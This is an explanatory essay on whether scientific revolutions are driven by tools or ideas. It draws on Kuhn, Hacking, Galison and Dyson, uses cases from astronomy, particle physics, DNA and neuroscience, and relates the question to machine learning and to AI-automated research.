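# Tool-driven and idea-driven scientific revolutions, and which kind machine learning has had

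## Scientific revolutions and the parts of machine learning

A scientific revolution is a major change in how scientists describe their subject and do their work. Historians and philosophers disagree about what usually causes one. Readers of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) tend to look for a new concept or theory that explains known things in a new way, and a revolution that starts this way is called idea-driven. Others look for a tool-driven revolution, in which a new instrument, technique or resource reveals new things to explain. The same question arises for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples. Astronomy has a fairly clear example of each kind, less than seventy years apart.

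In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published *On the Revolutions*, which put the Sun near the centre of the universe and set the Earth moving around it. He wanted to replace the system of the second-century astronomer Ptolemy, in which each planet moved on a small circle whose centre travelled around a larger one. That centre moved uniformly only as measured from an off-centre point called the equant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nicolaus Copernicus* (2004), most scholars think the equant drove Copernicus to look for another arrangement, because it broke Aristotle's rule that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. He relied heavily on Ptolemy's observations. He also spent nearly twenty years making his own, but he had probably adopted the Sun-centred scheme by 1514, before most of that work. The scheme explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards (we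 watch them from a moving Earth), and it tied each planet's period to its place in the order, from Mercury's 80 days to Saturn's 30 years. But Kuhn noted that its predictions for the planets were no better than Ptolemy's.

In 1609 Galileo Galilei heard a rumour that a Dutchman had made a spyglass. He worked out how one might function and fitted two lenses into a lead tube. His first attempt made objects appear three times closer, and a later one more than thirty times. In *Sidereus Nuncius* (1610), he reported mountains on the Moon, more than ten times as many stars as anyone had known, and four bodies circling Jupiter that nobody had seen before. Nobody could have found those four bodies by rearranging the naked-eye records. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in a passage that Rickard reposted as *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk*, picked the telescope as a prime example of a tool-driven revolution.

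The two cases are also connected. If Venus circles the Sun, it should show a full range of phases like the Moon's, but according to the OpenStax astronomy textbook, no one imagined testing this before the telescope. Galileo saw the phases later in 1610. The telescope made an old idea testable, and that idea gave the observation much of its importance. The phases ruled out Ptolemy's system but didn't settle the matter. According to slides from NYU, they were also consistent with Tycho Brahe's system, in which Venus goes around the Sun while the Sun goes around a stationary Earth. For a while astronomers also had good arguments against Copernicus based on the apparent sizes of celestial bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Galileo Galilei* (2005) traces these arguments to a poor understanding of the telescope's optics.

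### Kuhn's sequence

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for an achievement that a whole scientific community recognises and that supplies its model problems and solutions for a time. Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions and Maxwell's mathematical treatment of the electromagnetic field were both paradigms. At first a paradigm solves a few pressing problems and leaves an enormous amount undone. Kuhn called the remaining work "normal science". Researchers measure the quantities that matter under the paradigm, check them against its predictions, and extend the paradigm to cases where its application is unclear. They treat a failure as a puzzle that a competent person should be able to solve. They don't look for new kinds of phenomena, and they are often intolerant of other people's new theories.

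An anomaly is a result that violates a paradigm's expectations. Kuhn thought that every paradigm always has some, so one more does little damage. A crisis begins when the best researchers fail to resolve an anomaly for so long that their colleagues lose confidence. Scientists then propose competing versions of the paradigm, which, as Kuhn put it, loosens the rules of normal puzzle-solving. Eventually one alternative may attract enough leading researchers to replace the old framework. Kuhn's standard example was Ptolemaic astronomy. Astronomers could remove any particular discrepancy by adjusting the compounded circles, but the system's complexity grew far faster than its accuracy, and correcting an error in one place tended to produce one in another.

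The replacement step makes this a model of idea-driven revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), Kuhn thought that a typical change of paradigm reorganises familiar material conceptually, as relativity did, without a large infusion of new results. Words such as "mass" and "simultaneous" change their meaning, the standards for good work change, and the new framework may leave unsolved some problems that the old one had apparently solved. Kuhn concluded that evidence and logic alone cannot settle the choice between the two frameworks. Critics attacked this view fiercely, and he later softened some of it.

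On this account, better instruments mostly serve normal science. Atwood's machine gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law almost a century after Newton's *Principia*, and Kuhn argued that measurements with the machine would have meant nothing without that book. Coulomb's law of electrical attraction is a harder example for Kuhn, because Coulomb found it by building special apparatus to measure the force between point charges, where people using ordinary pan balances had found no simple regularity. Kuhn answered that the design of the apparatus depended on the prior idea that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

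X-rays fit the model less well. Röntgen came upon them in 1895 using the kind of cathode-ray equipment that many European laboratories already had. No accepted theory ruled them out, yet Lord Kelvin at first called them an elaborate hoax, and experimenters had to redo finished work because they had not known to control for the rays. Kuhn granted that the discovery forced a paradigm change on part of the scientific community and contributed to the crisis that led to twentieth-century physics. He also granted that the results that lead to novelty require special apparatus, but added that ordinarily only someone who knows precisely what to expect notices the novelty.

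So Kuhn's model does need instruments, because they help researchers find the anomalies, but the rest of the revolution comes from new theory. It is hard to judge how far this account rests on historical evidence, because Kuhn admitted in his preface that, apart from brief asides, he had said nothing about the role of technological advance. He believed that the evidence he left out would not overturn his main theses.

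### Whether revolutions happen at all

Hardly anyone who studies science professionally now accepts Kuhn's model in detail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and many historians doubt the notion of a scientific revolution itself. The historian Steven Shapin opened *The Scientific Revolution*, his 1996 book on the period from Copernicus to Newton, with the words "There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution". He found instead "a diverse array of cultural practices", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review. One reason for the doubt is that nobody has found a single description that covers all the changes in theory, method, instruments and social organisation over 150 years. The other is that the supposed revolutionaries, on close study, still held partly to the old traditions. Copernicus, for example, wanted to restore a rule of Aristotle's. Stephen Toulmin and June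 Goodfield, writing a year before Kuhn, thought that thorough-going revolutions in science were "just about out of the question".

One response is to set a strict standard, as the historian I. B. Cohen did. He required that the scientists involved see themselves as revolutionaries and their contemporaries agree, that documentary histories treat the episode as a revolution, and that later historians and later scientists in the field both concur. Copernicus's work fails these tests because he was conservative and few people paid attention to it for half a century. Max Planck's radiation law of 1900 became a pillar of quantum theory, but even Kuhn found it hard to justify the claim that Planck was a revolutionary in 1900, or thought he was one. The philosopher Brad Wray sets a looser standard, under which a revolution need not be abrupt as long as the change is thorough and happens to a whole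 community.

Wray's version is more useful for asking about causes because it lets a slow transformation count and does not require that anybody intended it. But if people recognise a revolution by its consequences, they choose its beginning afterwards, and that choice can decide whether the cause appears to be an idea or a tool. The new astronomy begins with an idea if it is dated from 1543, but with a telescope if it is dated from 1609. The problem is worse for machine learning because its participants can call their own work revolutionary, but the later historians in Cohen's tests do not exist yet.

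### How a neural network learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A conventional program follows instructions written by hand, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a network as layers of connected units, loosely inspired by the brain's neurons, in which a number called a weight represents the strength of each connection. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes it on. In a network for images, the first layers might learn to detect edges, and deeper layers might learn to combine these into faces or objects. The edge detectors emerge as training adjusts the weights, without anyone programming them.

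The adjustment itself is simple arithmetic. Take a network with a single weight, set at 2, which multiplies whatever comes in. For an input of 3 it gives 6, and suppose the right answer is 9. Score the error as the square of the gap, (6 − 9)² = 9. Calculus gives the slope of the error as the weight changes, here 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, and the minus sign means that raising the weight will lower the error. The training rule is

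new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes from 2 to 2.18, the output from 6 to 6.54, and the error from 9 to about 6.05. Training a large model means doing this for billions of weights at once, repeatedly, on new examples. A procedure called backpropagation makes this practical by finding the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass through the layers.

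This requires several things, each of which researchers can improve separately. The first is hardware. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw images, which takes many small calculations done side by side, and training a network takes the same sort of calculation. Faster processors don't change the training rule, but they let researchers apply it more often or to a larger network. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train or run a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

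Datasets supply the examples a network learns from. In some, people have labelled each item with the right answer. In others, the data already contain the answer, as when a network has to predict the next word of a text. Models tend to lack what their training data lack, and current systems do worse in languages that are rare in those data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The network learns nothing from it if researchers keep it out of the training data, but they can use the scores to compare systems and decide which line of work to pursue. Scores from before release often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

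The architecture specifies which calculations the network performs and how they connect. Most leading models now use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism weighs how much each part of the input matters for interpreting the others, for instance which words in a sentence bear most on its meaning. The learning algorithm is the rule that turns errors into new weights, and the rule above is its simplest version. Researchers have added other techniques, such as extra rounds of training after the main one and methods that let a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. Since early 2025, a growing part of the improvement in capabilities has come from these techniques and from extra compute at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in the initial training.

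Processors and datasets are easy to classify as tools, like the telescope. Architectures and learning algorithms look more like ideas, since a person can write one down before any machine has run it. Yet a laboratory that trains an existing transformer design on new data is using a technique that someone else developed, much as an astronomer uses a telescope. And a method of reasoning in intermediate steps is of little use to anyone without the computing power to run them. Whether a given shift was tool-driven therefore depends partly on where one draws the line between tools and ideas, and philosophers also dispute the tests for drawing it.

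### Why the cause matters for AI

Scientists already use AI systems to review literature, analyze data and design experiments. In automated research, as the term is used here, such systems would choose, run and interpret much of the work themselves. If they also thought a hundred times faster than people, how much sooner the next revolution came would depend on what had been delaying it.

Whether scientific revolutions have mostly been driven by tools or by ideas matters because it affects how much they would speed up if thinking became faster. In an invented example, a revolution takes ten years, with nine spent waiting for an instrument and one spent working out what its results mean. Thinking a hundred times faster would cut that one year to about four days, but the revolution would still take about nine years. If the instrument took one year and the thinking took nine, the same speedup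 would cut the total to about thirteen months.

Neither case is that simple. Fast thinkers can also design instruments, and Galileo built a telescope better than the Dutch ones within months of hearing a rumour about them. And if Kuhn was right, scientists seriously consider a new idea only after anomalies have accumulated, and precise apparatus reveals those anomalies. Machine learning has a further difficulty, because its experiments run on the same kind of processors as the AI systems that would devise them. Any processor used for faster thinking is unavailable for experiments, and developing a leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

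## Case studies from physics: Hacking, Galison and Dyson

The philosopher Ian Hacking, the historian of physics Peter Galison and Freeman Dyson made different claims about how science advances, but people who think Kuhn gave theory too much credit usually cite all three and often treat them as allies. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves, Magnetism and Machine Grease*, for example, names Galison as the best exponent of tool-driven science and cites Dyson as its authority. Hacking argued that experimenters can make discoveries without a theory to guide them. Galison argued that theory, experiment and instruments each change at their own pace, and that none of them permanently leads the others. Only Dyson argued that new tools open new directions in science more often than new ideas do, so the other two support his claim less than its admirers suppose.

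### Hacking: experiment with a life of its own

The second half of Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) is about laboratory work. In its chapter *Experiment*, he complained that philosophers of science constantly discuss theories and say almost nothing about experiment. In *Were experiments ever neglected?*, Simons and Vagelli later examined whether this was historically fair. Hacking also collected cases in which the observer had no theory of the thing observed, whereas Kuhn thought that people ordinarily need precise expectations to notice anything new.

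In 1669 Rasmus Bartholin described Iceland spar, a clear crystal that shows two images of whatever lies behind it. Christiaan Huygens soon found a rule for the paths of the two rays, but a full explanation came only in the 1820s, when Augustin Fresnel worked out that light waves vibrate across their direction of travel. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel was testing coloured filters for viewing the Sun when he noticed that some passed a lot of heat and little light. He then held thermometers in the spectrum from a prism and got his highest reading just beyond the visible red, from what is now called infrared radiation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, Herschel had no theory of the phenomenon when he began this work. Hacking wrote that Bartholin and others like him "were attempting to form theories", but that the observations came first.

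Equipment can also set the direction of research with little guidance from theory. At the Princeton-Pennsylvania Accelerator in the late 1960s, one group used almost the same apparatus to make four sets of measurements on the decays of a single kind of particle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the group could attempt the harder measurements later because it had become more skilled with the apparatus.

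These cases refute the claim that theory always comes first. They give less support to the view that tools usually come first, because in both cases an observation preceded theory without a new instrument prompting it. Bartholin needed only a crystal from Iceland, and both prisms and thermometers were old by Herschel's time. Hacking himself did not claim that tools usually come first. He thought the order differed between sciences and between stages of the same science, so the general question had no right answer.

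Hacking's best-known argument concerns a different question, whether things too small to see really exist. A friend had told him about a search for quarks, particles with a fraction of the electron's charge, on a small niobium ball. To adjust the ball's charge, the experimenters sprayed it with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real", a line that Galison (1986) quoted in his review of the book. His reasoning was roughly that physicists build devices that rely on what electrons dependably do, and use them to investigate something less certain. The devices often work, and they go on working when theorists revise their account of what an electron is, so the builders' confidence in electrons cannot rest on any one theory. Hacking's main example was a source of electrons that mostly spin the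 same way, which physicists used to show that one of the weak nuclear interactions distinguishes left from right.

This matters for tool-driven revolutions because an instrument could hardly overturn a theory if people's trust in the instrument depended on that theory. In the nineteenth century, for example, Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes small objects, is essential to how microscopes form images. This changed the theory of the microscope a great deal, but biologists went on believing what they saw. The revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of Hacking's reasons for this trust. A biologist can inject or stain a cell and watch it change as expected, and several kinds of microscope that work on different physical principles show the same pattern of dots inside cells. But the spinning-electron experiment also counts against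 a simple tools-first reading, because an existing theory had predicted the effect it found.

Galison accepted most of this but objected to the special rank Hacking gave to manipulation. In 1932 Carl Anderson photographed the track of a positron crossing a lead plate. Dozens of laboratories soon repeated the result, but many years passed before anyone could use positrons to probe anything else. Physicists accepted the Z particle in 1983 after computers helped them pick a few events out of an enormous background, although nobody was manipulating Z particles. Galison proposed widening the notion of intervention to include manipulating and simulating data.

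### Galison: pictures and counts

Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) is a history of particle physics told through its detectors, which he sorted into two traditions. The image tradition began with the cloud chamber, which Charles Wilson developed around 1900 to imitate weather in the laboratory. A charged particle passing through damp air leaves a trail of droplets, which a camera records. Photographic emulsions and the bubble chamber later recorded particle tracks in other materials. The logic tradition began with the Geiger-Müller counter, which gives an electrical pulse when a particle passes, and continued with spark chambers and wire chambers. A counter reveals little about any single particle, but it can register many, and physicists can wire several counters together so that only certain combinations of pulses count.

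These instruments encouraged different standards of proof. Physicists who worked with images hoped for a "golden event", one photograph so clear that nobody could dispute it, whereas those who worked with counters argued from statistics. The difference appeared within a single team in the 1970s, when physicists at the Gargamelle bubble chamber were looking for a new kind of weak interaction. Some members gave particular weight to one photograph of an electron struck by a neutrino. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found it decisive that the candidate events were distributed differently in space from the background of stray neutrons.

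Teachers passed these habits on to their students. Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, traced one line from Robert Millikan to Anderson to Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber. Physicists of the logic tradition rejected Luis Alvarez's factory-style bubble chamber because they wanted to build, run and analyse their own experiments. The two traditions merged only in the last quarter of the twentieth century. David Gooding, reviewing the book in the same symposium, gave the time projection chamber as an example of this merger. It uses electronic pulses and computer analysis to make three-dimensional pictures of large numbers of events.

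So a detector supplied physicists with data and also affected what they would accept as a discovery. This account gives instruments a larger role than Kuhn's model does, but does not put them first.

### Why the breaks do not line up

Galison divided twentieth-century physics into three subcultures: theory, experiment and instrument making. Each had its own journals and conferences, and some universities came to award doctorates for work on instruments alone. A break in one need not come with a break in the others. The quantum mechanics of 1926–27 overturned the theory of the atom, but experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Physicists also kept measuring the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, as theory moved from classical electromagnetism to Niels Bohr's early quantum theory and then to quantum mechanics.

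There is a practical reason for this. Someone testing a radical theory wants instruments that everybody already trusts, and someone with a new instrument first checks that it reproduces familiar results. If the theory and the instrument were both new, a surprising reading could be due to either. Galison, in *Trading Zone*, compared physicists to bricklayers, who stagger the joints in a wall to keep it from collapsing.

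Kuhn, by contrast, thought that theory and observation change together in a revolution. One of his standard examples was mass, which he thought Newton's followers and Einstein's could measure in the same way only at low speeds. Galison replied with the experiments of Kaufmann and Bucherer, who measured the mass of very fast electrons by deflecting them with electric and magnetic fields. Hendrik Lorentz, Max Abraham, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein meant different things by "mass", but all four accepted that these measurements were relevant to their theories. Kaufmann's early results went against Lorentz's theory, and Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin", meaning that he didn't know what to do next. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the work properly, but he calculated predictions for the experiment and designed his own version of it.

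Galison was equally critical of the older view that observations accumulate steadily while theories come and go. According to a review of the book in American Scientist, he denied both that data drive theory and that theory constrains data. He expected "rough parity" between the three subcultures. Theorists face stubborn constraints too, since changing a sign in an equation may break a symmetry or make the theory's particles vanish. In a later retrospective essay, *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison described attempts to make any one subculture the "unmoved prime mover" as doomed.

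That claim is much weaker than the tool thesis. It allows instruments to lead in one decade and theory in the next, and it includes no estimate of how often either happens. Someone who claims that tools always lead makes the same mistake Galison found in historians who put theory first, with the order reversed.

Galison applied this evenly in his work on relativity, which is on Dyson's list of idea-driven revolutions. Einstein introduced his definition of simultaneity with an example about trains and clocks. Galison found that Swiss clockmakers were seeking patents on ways to synchronise railway clocks in 1904 and 1905, while Einstein was working in the patent office, where he or a colleague would have handled such applications. Poincaré, who had compared simultaneity to telegraphers exchanging signals, was president of the Paris Bureau of Longitude, which used telegraph signals to fix positions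 on maps. The evidence that the patents influenced Einstein is circumstantial. Galison described the procedure for setting two clocks as an intersection of physics, engineering and philosophy, belonging equally to each, and did not conclude that clocks caused relativity.

### Trading zones

Having separated the subcultures, Galison had to explain how experimenters and theorists manage to work together if they disagree about what exists and what counts as proof. He took his answer from anthropologists who study trade. Two peoples can agree on a rate of exchange while attaching different meanings to the goods. A "trading zone" is a place, literal or not, where scientists do something similar. An experimenter can use a theorist's prediction, for example, even if the theorist is completely convinced of it and the experimenter sees it as one more curious hypothesis to try on the next run. Where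 trade continues, people often develop a pidgin, a simplified language for a limited purpose. If children grow up speaking it, the pidgin can develop into a full language, called a creole.

The wartime radar laboratory at MIT is Galison's clearest example. It started in late 1940 and employed 3,900 people by the end of the war. Radar used microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of an ordinary electrical component, so the energy radiated away from the wires and resistors that engineers knew how to analyse. Physicists could start from Maxwell's equations instead, but the calculations were too complicated for everyday design. The theorist Julian Schwinger gradually adopted an engineering technique called the equivalent circuit. To include a loudspeaker in a calculation, an engineer can replace it with an imaginary circuit that behaves the same way at its terminals, and ignore what happens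 inside the loudspeaker. Schwinger and his colleagues did this for the hollow pipes that carry microwaves.

After the war Schwinger returned to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact, in which physicists could not follow processes at arbitrarily high energies. He put the details he did not need into a few parameters and calculated only what an experiment could measure. This was his version of renormalisation, one of the central methods of postwar physics, and he said that the microwave work had led him to it. Wartime microwave equipment also allowed Willis Lamb and others to make precise measurements that helped advance the theory.

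This is strong evidence that building instruments can change the most abstract physics, but it is hard to credit the change to tools or ideas alone. Lamb's measurements fit Dyson's pattern, in which a tool reveals something new to explain. Schwinger, however, took a way of thinking from the engineers, and he could in principle have arrived at it without radar.

### Simulation, between theory and experiment

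Computer simulation is even harder to classify. In 1946 the physicists at Los Alamos wanted to know whether a fusion bomb would work. Their equations were too complicated to solve, and no laboratory could reach the necessary temperature of about a hundred million degrees. So they ran more than a million punched cards through the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Even the ENIAC could not model the whole problem, so Stanislaw Ulam looked for a more efficient way to use it.

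The result was the Monte Carlo method, which Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis described in print in 1949. To estimate the chance of winning a pure-luck game of solitaire, one can play many games and count the wins. A physicist can treat a neutron in plutonium the same way. A computer uses random numbers to choose whether the neutron scatters, gets absorbed or splits a nucleus, according to known probabilities. It then follows whatever comes out, and repeats this for many neutrons. Ulam and Metropolis also gave a purely mathematical example, finding the volume of an irregular shape inside a twenty-dimensional cube. Cutting each side into ten parts gives 10²⁰ small boxes, far too many to check. Instead one can pick 10,000 points at random and see what fraction fall inside the shape. If about half do, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point, however many dimensions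 there are.

Galison, in *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*, found that users of the Monte Carlo method could not agree on what it was. John von Neumann wanted to use the computer as a physics laboratory uses a cyclotron. The chemist Gilbert King thought that random simulation matched nature more directly than any differential equation. The applied mathematicians John Hammersley and Keith Morton called its random element "a nuisance and a necessary evil". Yet bomb designers, chemists and statisticians all learned to generate random numbers on a machine and to reduce the error in their estimates, and they could discuss these techniques without resolving that disagreement. By the 1960s the method had its own journals and specialists, and Galison described it as a pidgin that had become a creole.

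A person can write the Monte Carlo method down on paper, but it was of little use for such problems without an electronic computer. The machine also shaped the physics. To calculate shock waves, von Neumann replaced a continuous gas with a row of beads joined by springs, chiefly because the calculating machines could handle it, and he hoped that about a hundred beads would be enough. He then had to argue that the beads represented a gas adequately. For this episode, asking whether the tool or the idea came first can establish only the order of events.

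### Dyson's stronger claim

Dyson generalised, writing in 1996 that great advances in science "usually result from new tools rather than from new doctrines" (quoted in MacTutor's *Freeman Dyson*). He made the claim more emphatically in *Imagined Worlds* (1997), where he wrote that new tools launch new directions in science "much more often than" new concepts do (quoted in *Transforming Technologies for Biology and Medicine in the 21st Century*). He supported this with a rough count of revolutions, and he thought most had been tool-driven even in physics, his own field.

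Part of Dyson's case, in the talk that Rickard reposted, was that Kuhn had based his idea of a revolution on only one example, the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. This is unfair to Kuhn, who discussed Copernicus, electricity and X-rays at length, although he did neglect technology.

Dyson's other writing was more balanced than his slogan. In his 1999 book *The Sun, the Genome, and the Internet*, he traced science to the fusion of a philosophical tradition, which supplied the concepts, and a tradition of skilled crafts, which supplied the tools (quoted in Lewtan, 2012, *Freeman Dyson on Tool-Creation, Technology, and What Makes a Scientific Revolution*). According to Quotewise, he compared Kuhn's picture with Galison's and concluded that "both pictures are true and neither is complete".

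In his 2012 essay in *Science*, Dyson likewise allowed that each picture was partly right, and he assigned part of the twentieth century to each. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, discussing the essay that week in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, took its thesis to be that tools drive revolutions "as much or even more" than ideas do, and that periods of each kind alternate and build on each other. "As much or even more" is a much weaker claim than "much more often". If the two kinds alternate, the useful question about a science is which phase it is in, and a long-run average would not answer that.

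### Steam engines and thermodynamics

*Science as a Craft Industry* (Dyson, 1998) opens with Dyson's grandfather, a Yorkshire blacksmith who forged boilers for export. Steam is also a favourite example of practice preceding theory. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, and James Watt patented his separate condenser, which saved a great deal of fuel, in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not publish a general analysis of how much work an engine can get out of heat until 1824.

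Carnot imagined an ideal engine that takes in heat at one temperature and gives some of it off at a lower one. He argued that no engine could do better, whatever its design or working substance, because if one did, a person could use it to drive the ideal engine backwards and obtain work for nothing. In modern form the greatest possible efficiency is

1 − (lower temperature ÷ higher temperature),

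with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent. Carnot still believed that heat was a fluid that passed through the engine undiminished. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius kept Carnot's conclusion about temperature, dropped the conserved fluid, and stated the laws of thermodynamics in something like their present form.

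The engine came first, and it is hard to see why anyone would have asked Carnot's question without it. That supports a modest version of Dyson's claim. But engines had been running for 112 years when Carnot asked his question. If a revolution's cause is whatever was missing before it, what was missing for most of that time was somebody to think about engines in general terms, or perhaps engines good enough to make the question worth money. Historians also disagree about how much Watt owed to Joseph Black's research on heat. And although the engine supplied the problem, the revolution explained a familiar machine in a new way, which is what Dyson said idea-driven revolutions do. Jogalekar, who sympathises with the tool thesis, lists thermodynamics among the conceptual revolutions in physics.

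### X-ray diffraction and DNA

Dyson gave two clear examples of tool-driven revolutions: Galileo's telescope and the use of X-rays to discover DNA's structure. X-rays have wavelengths close to the distance between atoms. When they pass through material in which atoms repeat regularly, the scattered waves reinforce one another in some directions and cancel in others, leaving a pattern on film. The closer together the marks are, the longer the distance they correspond to in the molecule. In May 1952, Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, working in London, took an exceptionally clear X-ray photograph of DNA fibres that had the X shape a helix produces. The spacing of the marks showed that the helix made one full turn every 34 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and that a unit repeated every 3.4 ångströms, so there were ten units to a turn.

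But the film recorded only how strong the scattered waves were, not how their peaks lined up, and without that nobody could calculate the atoms' positions from the pattern. One way round this was to guess a structure, build a scale model and check whether it would give the right pattern. James Watson and Francis Crick, in Cambridge, worked this way and took none of the crucial photographs. Their first model, in 1951, had three chains with the backbones on the inside, and Franklin saw at once that it was wrong. For the second they had her measurements, and Crick inferred from the crystal's symmetry that there were two chains running in opposite directions. They also had Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains equal amounts of the bases adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told them that textbooks showed some of the bases in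 the wrong form. In February 1953 Watson was moving cardboard cut-outs of the corrected bases around his desk when he saw that an adenine-thymine pair had the same shape as a guanine-cytosine pair.

That pairing, which no photograph showed, suggested how a cell could copy its genes, because each chain determines the other. Neither good photographs nor skill with models seems to have been enough on its own. Linus Pauling was the most accomplished model builder of the time, but he had poorer photographs, and early in 1953 he published an incorrect structure with three chains. Franklin had the best photographs and had worked out that there were two chains, but she had not yet worked out the pairing. The comparison is only suggestive, because Pauling and Franklin differed in many other ways.

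The dates are no simpler than those for steam, because they depend on what counts as the tool. Physicists discovered X-ray diffraction in 1912, and William Astbury published X-ray photographs of DNA in the 1930s. If the tool is diffraction in general, it had existed for four decades before the model of DNA, but if it is diffraction good enough to show a clear helix in wet DNA, less than a year passed between Franklin's photograph and the model. The second definition makes DNA a much better example of Dyson's thesis, but we don't have to choose it on historical grounds.

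### What chosen cases can prove

A single case can refute a universal claim, as Bartholin's crystal does for the claim that theory always comes first. A detailed case can also show how a tool has its effect, for example by changing what a group accepts as proof. But "more often" is a claim about frequency, and supporting it requires cases that don't come from the memory of someone who already holds a view. Galison (1988), in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, showed how earlier historians had gone wrong in this way. They wrote up great experiments when philosophers thought that knowledge rested on observation, then produced "example after example in which theory changed first" once philosophers decided that theory shaped observation. Both generations of historians used Antoine Lavoisier's overthrow of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.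 The first presented it as a triumph of experiment, and the second as a change of theory that altered what chemists saw.

Even people who broadly agree with Dyson classify the past differently. Dyson found mostly tool-driven revolutions in physics, whereas Jogalekar thinks physics looks more idea-driven than chemistry. He reasons that chemists and biologists depend more on tools such as X-ray diffraction because they study systems too complicated to work out from first principles. This is a sensible conjecture, but his own list shows how much the classification depends on judgement. He counts Friedrich Wöhler's making of urea in 1828 as a conceptual revolution because it put the substances of living things in the same category as all others, although the urea was an unexpected product of a laboratory experiment.

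Quantum theory, which Dyson called a prime example of an idea-driven revolution, has a similar history. *A Philosopher Looks at Science* points out that Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim, along with Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum, had measured the radiation from hot bodies and found that it departed from the accepted law. Those measurements were an important part of the background to Max Planck's introduction of quanta. If Dyson replied that the measurements only posed the problem and that Planck's idea made the revolution, he would have to say the same about Carnot and the steam engine, and perhaps about Franklin's photograph.

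## What makes a revolution tool-driven: a dispute in neuroscience

In *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, the philosopher John Bickle (2016) claimed that the field's revolutions of the previous sixty years "turn exclusively on the development of new experimental tools". The neuroscientist David Parker (2018) replied in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* that the same tools had played a minor role. Their disagreement helps show what calling a revolution "tool-driven" implies.

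Bickle named four revolutions. Fine electrodes let researchers record from single neurons in living animals. Gene targeting let them remove one chosen protein from a mouse. Scanners showed activity in small regions of the working human brain, and optogenetics let experimenters switch chosen neurons on or off with light. He examined gene targeting and optogenetics in detail.

### Motivating problems and hook experiments

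In the 1980s many neuroscientists suspected that animals learn through long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after intense activity. Richard Morris tested this by giving rats a drug that blocks a receptor the process needs. He put them in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. A rat could find the platform only by learning where it lay relative to objects around the room. The drugged rats did badly, though when a flag marked the platform, they did as well as other rats by the end of training. But the drug could also have disturbed the neurons' ordinary signalling, in which case the poor learning would be no evidence about potentiation.

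Bickle uses the term "motivating problem" for cases like this, where researchers want to do something in an experiment but can't with the tools they have. Kuhn's anomalies puzzle researchers, but here everyone in the field knew that the drug was too crude and why.

Mario Capecchi had recently found a way to disable ("knock out") a chosen gene in mice. In 1992 Alcino Silva and colleagues, in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory, used it to knock out the gene for one enzyme. In slices of the mice's brains, ordinary signalling between neurons was normal but potentiation was mostly missing, and the living mice never learned to find the hidden platform as quickly as their normal littermates. Five months later a group in Eric Kandel's laboratory reported on mice lacking one or another of four related enzymes. Only the mice without the enzyme called Fyn had weak potentiation, and only they learned the hidden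 platform poorly. (That result was less clean, because part of their hippocampus, a region needed for this kind of memory, had also developed abnormally.)

Bickle calls these "initial hook experiments", the first published results, usually in a leading journal, from applying a new tool to a phenomenon the field cares about. They persuade specialists that the tool works. "Second-phase" hook experiments then attract everybody else. For gene targeting, Bickle's examples include experiments on mice that lacked forms of CREB, a protein that helps switch on other genes. These mice could remember a task for up to an hour but not for a day.

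Optogenetics follows the same sequence. A neuron fires when enough charged particles flow into it through channels in its membrane. Channelrhodopsin, a protein from a green alga, is a channel that opens in blue light. Researchers put its gene into a disabled virus, add a genetic switch so that only one type of neuron makes the protein, and inject the virus into an animal's brain. Light from an implanted fibre then makes those neurons fire. In 2007 Karl Deisseroth's laboratory used this method on neurons deep in the brains of sleeping mice. The mice woke sooner when the light flashed more than five times per second, but not when it flashed once per second.

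Tonegawa's laboratory ran the second-phase experiments. His group tagged the neurons that were most active while a mouse explored a harmless cage, then reactivated them with light while the mouse received shocks in a different cage. The mouse froze in fear when it was returned to the first cage, although it had never received a shock there.

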